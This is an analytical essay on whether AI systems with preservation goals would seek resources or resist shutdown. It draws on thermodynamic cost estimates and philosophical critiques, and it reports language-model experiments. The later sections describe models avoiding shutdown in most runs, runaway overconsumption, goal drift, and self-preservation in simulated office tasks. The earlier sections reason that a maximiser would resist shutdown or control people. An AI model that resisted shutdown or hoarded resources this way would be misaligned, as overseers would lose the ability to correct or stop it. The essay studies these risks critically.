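Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it has no other goal, it has reason to keep counting and to build better counting equipment.

Both examples depend on probability, not thermodynamics. The broom would keep fetching water even if cauldrons never leaked, as long as it could not rule out a leak, and Bostrom's machine would keep counting its paperclips even if they never rusted.

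### From decay to a standing demand

Thermodynamics suggests another argument, which we can call the upkeep argument and which works even if the system has no doubts. The object keeps decaying, and reversing the decay takes free energy. A system that has to keep the object unchanged therefore needs free energy, and has a reason to secure a supply, for as long as the goal lasts.

The argument is weakest where it infers from decay that repair is needed. Some disturbances need no repair because a barrier stops them, as in passive memories. For example, a broom enchanted to keep an open cauldron full could replace the few millimetres of water that evaporate each day, or it could put on a tight lid and stop work.

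Even where repair is necessary and requires some energy at all times, it does not necessarily require a lot. The amount depends on how long and how reliably the state has to last, so the exact wording of the goal matters.

### Four preservation goals

The example below is a one-gigabyte record, or eight billion bits, at room temperature. The figures are theoretical minimums and exclude the energy a decoder needs to find errors.

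If the goal is only that the record exist at some moment, the system has to write it once. Overwriting bits with unknown values takes at least 2.3 × 10^-11 joules in total. With ordinary clocked hardware, reducing the rate of writing errors takes more energy, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate. Later changes to the record don't affect the goal, so the system needs no more energy after that.

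Suppose the record has to last a thousand years, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of losing any bit. If heat is the only threat and the attempt time is a nanosecond, a barrier of about 82 kT per bit is enough and needs no power. Making the record last ten times as long, or making it ten times as safe, takes another 2.3 kT of barrier per bit. If persistent noise flips each physical bit once a year, repair takes about 3 × 10^-18 watts, or about a ten-millionth of a joule over the thousand years. The repair energy is proportional to the time, but greater reliability adds much less, because a good code's chance of failure falls exponentially with its size.

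Holding the record forever at the same power would take infinite energy, but the first trillion years would take only about 100 joules, the energy in six milligrams of sugar. A memory of fixed size with a constant yearly risk of failure will eventually fail. A memory has any chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk keeps falling, for example in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of years so far. The risks for all years then add up to only 1.64 times the risk in the first year. A memory that repairs itself by a local rule could in principle reduce its risk this way if its width grew with the logarithm of t. But if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, any finite energy supply eventually runs out.

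A goal of preserving the record with the highest possible probability has no stopping point, even for a fixed period. The minimum power grows only with the logarithm of reliability. For a bit that escapes its well once a second, one watt could in theory keep the chance of error at any moment to about 1 in 10^(10^20). Long before reliability reached that level, fire or theft would threaten the bit far more than heat. A system that maximised the bit's safety would therefore use nearly all its resources against threats other than thermal noise.

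| Goal | If barriers stop the disturbances | If persistent noise requires repair | Effect of demanding more reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the state once | Energy at the start only | Energy at the start only | Logarithmic |
| Hold it until a date | No power; a later date needs a slightly higher barrier | Energy proportional to time | Logarithmic |
| Hold it for ever | No power if the state is the equilibrium; otherwise any barrier eventually fails | Infinite total energy at low power | Logarithmic, but the risk must keep falling |
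| Hold it with the highest possible probability | No barrier is high enough | No power is high enough | No stopping point |

The upkeep argument therefore establishes a continuing demand only when a state needs repair. The demand at any one time becomes unlimited only when the goal is to maximise the probability of success, as in the cauldron problem.

### Why the demand could stay small

A system can often choose a durable form for what it has to preserve. If its goal is to preserve a book's text, it could write the text in quartz glass and switch itself off. It has less choice if the goal is to preserve a particular object or animal. A painting has to keep its original pigments, so the system can only slow their decay with darkness, cold and dry air. A living animal needs food, unless the goal allows freezing and the animal can survive it.

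A memory can repair itself by following a fixed local rule, such as Toom's rule, so repair does not require an intelligent system to stay in charge. An AI system could build such a memory, connect it to a power supply and leave.

Holding a state fixed can take little power even when the equipment is very inefficient. Refreshing a 16-gigabyte module of ordinary computer memory takes hundreds of millions of times the theoretical minimum power, but that is only about a quarter of a watt, which a solar panel of roughly a hundred square centimetres could supply on average. This need gives a system reason to obtain and protect that small supply, but no reason to obtain a gigawatt.

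### Reserves, spare machines and other threats

The reply to this last point is that a supply can fail. A system that needs a quarter of a watt without interruption has reason to store energy, and the size of the store depends on how long outages last. If they last a month on average, and longer ones are exponentially rarer, enough energy for 14 months covers all but one outage in a million, and reducing the risk tenfold takes another 2.3 months' worth. If very long outages are more common, so that the chance of one lasting more than x months is 1/x, the same coverage takes enough energy for 83,000 years, or about 180 megawatt-hours for the memory module, and each further tenfold reduction in risk requires a store ten times as large.

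The repair equipment also needs repair. If each of five machines has a 1 per cent chance of breaking in any month, and the working machines always rebuild the broken ones by the end of the month, all five will break in the same month only about once in 800 million years. But this assumes the machines break independently and never run out of parts. A single flood could destroy all five if they stood in the same building. Rebuilding a machine may also require mines and factories, which need far more energy and material than the repairs.

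No theorem gives the minimum energy needed to counter other threats, such as a thief or an asteroid. Protecting the object could mean locking a door or controlling everyone who might come near it. A system that maximises safety has some reason to prefer control, even though holding the object against noise and decay takes little energy.

The people who run the system could threaten its goal by switching it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has no preference about tampering with the button in itself. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if it stays on will try to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will press the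 button itself.

A system that preserves something has a strong reason to stay on if the object needs constant upkeep, such as a memory that must be repaired every day. If the system has already written the record in glass, staying on makes the record only slightly safer. But even a tiny gain in safety is enough for the theorem to apply, because it depends only on which outcome the agent prefers and not on how strongly. A pure maximiser would therefore still resist shutdown unless it valued something else, such as following instructions.

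### Useful resources and pursued resources

Recent philosophical criticism questions whether agents that find resources useful will seek them without limit. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that certain resources would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue those resources. The third, which is much stronger, is that agents will pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad points out that money would help with many human goals, but most people do not rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law.

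*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that these arguments assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas in practice an agent must make trade-offs among its values. The upkeep argument has the same gap. It shows that free energy is useful to some systems with preservation goals, but not how much they would take from others to get it.

Even a small second concern can limit the resources a system uses to protect an object. Suppose the system assigns a value of 1 to the object's survival and one billionth to each unit of resources it leaves for others. Starting from certain loss, each unit it uses for protection divides the risk of loss by ten. The ninth unit reduces the risk by 9 × 10^-9 and is worth using, but the tenth reduces it by only 9 × 10^-10, so the system stops at nine. If the risk falls only as 1/x, where x is the number of units used, the system stops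 at about 32,000. A system that assigns no value to what it leaves for others never stops in either case.

The calculation applies a rule that *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) calls the resource balance principle. A rational system moves resources to wherever they add most to its expected score, until an extra unit would add the same amount anywhere. The essay predicts that such systems will try to make every joule and every atom count. If the score gives some value to leaving resources alone, the system weighs that value against other uses. A system scored only on protecting one object puts every spare joule into protecting it.

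*Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes the same point about self-preservation. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. To predict whether an agent will resist shutdown, we need to know all its goals and how it weighs them.

### Whether most goals favour staying on

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that covers every way of redistributing rewards among the possible states of a simple world. Under most of these redistributions, the best policy keeps options open and so avoids shutdown. For example, if an agent can end up in any of 100 final states and the rewards are random, shutdown has only a 1% chance of being the best state.

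Thorstad replies by imagining that the example also contains Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland adds a thousand final states, the same counting implies that the agent would enter it about 91 per cent of the time. If that worked, Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI systems safe. But if Dreamland would fail because a capable agent would treat all those states as much the same, then counting states is also weak evidence about shutdown.

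The objection is especially relevant to preservation goals, because designers do not choose them at random. If the score depends only on the object, a state in which the object is safe and the system is off can score as highly as any other. Whether the system would resist shutdown then depends on how much the object still needs the system's protection, rather than on what would be true under most possible goals.

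In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. An agent with a preservation goal might therefore build a shelter or store fuel. Gallow also found a bias towards keeping options open but, according to Thorstad, argued that disempowering humans might close off options, partly because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

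*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but suggests that the claim may predict little. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we cannot always tell which of its options would give it more power. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. For a system with limited means that maintains a single archive, the details of the archive are probably more useful for prediction.

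Another objection concerns what it means for an action to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that neither accounts based on probability nor accounts based on how well an action fits the goal support the dangerous version of convergence. This objection applies directly to the cauldron example, in which another pail counts as useful if it raises the probability of success at all.

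### Whether a system would keep its own goal

To preserve something for a thousand years, a system may need to keep the same goal for that long. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their goals, because a system that changes its goal is less likely to achieve the old one. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require a system to protect its goals. An agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when it stops acting on it.

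A critic in the online debate about *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to keep it. The critic argued that if she does not press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still has the goal and must keep it to finish the wall.

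The disagreement is about whether an agent judges the future by its present goal or by the goal it will have then. If the agent's goal is preservation and explicitly covers the next thousand years, it seems the agent should judge those years by that goal, so Marian's critic has the stronger case here. But even if rationality requires an agent to keep its goal, a real AI system may still drift away from it.

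### Goals with a target instead of a maximum

Some researchers want to change the form of AI systems' goals. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) recommend testing AI systems on goals modelled on homeostasis, the way an organism keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. Each quantity has a target, and both too much and too little are bad. A common penalty is the square of the distance from the target, so an error of 10 in one quantity (a penalty of 100) is worse than an error of 5 in each of two (a total of 50). This encourages the system to attend to whichever quantity is furthest from its target.

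*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) trained small simulated agents with a goal of this kind. An agent's energy falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The target is zero, and the run ends if the energy goes above 1 or below −1. The agent therefore needs a meal about every 33 steps to stay near the target, but eating more than ten meals in quick succession from the target level would end the run. The agent must keep eating, and there is a clear limit on how much it can usefully eat, but the goal doesn't limit how much food an agent might store elsewhere.

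In a later version, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent can have an accident that leaves it unable to move until its partner feeds it. While both agents can move, each has a 1 in 2000 chance of an accident at every step. The agents therefore depend on each other for repair, and one that looked after only itself would eventually have no partner able to feed it.

A target removes the reason to collect ever more of a quantity but does not fully solve the cauldron problem. Random disturbances keep pushing the quantity away from its target, so the average squared error stays above zero even when the quantity is right on average. A system that minimises this error still has reason to make the quantity steadier, perhaps by sealing the room and keeping everyone out. Extra precision can also take much more power, as when a freely diffusing protein is confined to a smaller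 space. Scoring every value within a range equally would make small fluctuations harmless, but the system could still try to make leaving the range ever less likely.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes agents that aim for a particular expected value instead of the largest one. If the goal were a 99 per cent chance of keeping the object safe, the agent would have no reason to pursue 99.9 per cent. Taken literally, this goal would also require the agent to make the object less safe if the chance were already 99.9 per cent. A limit on effort gives no protection if the agent can, with little effort, build a second system without that limit and leave the work to it. To prevent this, the goal would have to penalize the agent for the second system's side effects.

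### Tests with language models

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could keep to such goals over many steps. They ran two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, through ten trials of 100 steps each on every task. At each step, the model received the current numbers and its reward as text and returned the amounts to consume or harvest.

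Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target despite random disturbances, but they often failed with two. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had already overshot the target for one quantity by about 300 when it began to consume 15 units at a time, then 20, then 25. It should have consumed none and waited. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. In another trial, the same model did well for about 40 steps before it began to overshoot.

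Another task used two quantities without upper targets. Each unit of a quantity was worth less as that quantity's total grew, so the best plan was to harvest both. The models could harvest a combined ten units per step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to harvesting only one quantity and finished with totals of 1076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still finished with 125 and 1105. On a task with a renewable food supply, one model took too much and slowed the supply's recovery, while the other let the supply reach its maximum and then took too little.

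Unlike the broom, which overfills the cauldron because more water raises its expected score, GPT-4o mini lowered its score by consuming more. A system can therefore use more and more resources by mistake, without any reasoning about safety or power. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest several causes, including a tendency to copy recent actions and a default towards maximising one thing. The later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appeared only with several objectives.

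The paper reports selected examples of failure but no overall failure rate, and some trials succeeded to the end. Both models are also far behind current ones, so the results are better evidence that this kind of failure can happen than that current models are prone to it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives some support to the copying explanation. In a simulated stock-trading task, models that read a record of a weaker model drifting from its goal often drifted from theirs too, and did not return to it. The effect varied greatly between this task and one in a simulated emergency room. The paper's introduction also describes the opposite risk, that an agent that holds firmly to its goal may be harder to correct.

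Shutdown experiments come closer to the cauldron example because they give models a limited task. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and answered later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

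A bounded task therefore does not guarantee that a model will accept shutdown. But the models had been told to finish the problems, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, so confusion about priorities explains much of it. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested a wider range of situations, with seven tasks based on the work of a remote office assistant and 168 runs per model. The tasks varied, among other things, in whether anyone was monitoring the model and whether it could finish honestly. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases of self-preservation or similar behaviour, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent. If having a goal were enough to produce this behaviour, the cases should be spread more evenly across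 models and tasks.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a less direct test, which puts a model in conflicting roles and checks whether its decisions stay consistent. A model that favours its own survival might decide the same case differently when it has something to lose.

Tests of preservation goals also need a definition that separates ordinary upkeep from unwanted self-protection. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a language model to score responses from 0 to 1 for unintended intermediate goals that nobody explicitly requested, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. For a system whose task is to keep an archive powered, buying a spare battery is clearly part of the job, but buying a power station probably is not. The line between them depends on how reliable the archive has to be, so whoever sets the goal also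 needs to specify the required reliability.
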